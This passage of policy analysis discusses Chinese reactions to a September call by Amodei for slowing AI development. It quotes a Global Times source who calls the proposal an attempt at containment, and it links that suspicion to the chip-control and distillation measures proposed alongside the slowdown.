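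Chinese reactions to the September call for a slowdown show how mistrust now affects even proposals meant to reduce the danger. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Other Chinese experts in the article thought supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aimed to contain China. State media choose quotations carefully, so these are weak evidence of what officials think in private. But Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation along with the slowdown, so readers in Beijing had reason to connect it with containment.
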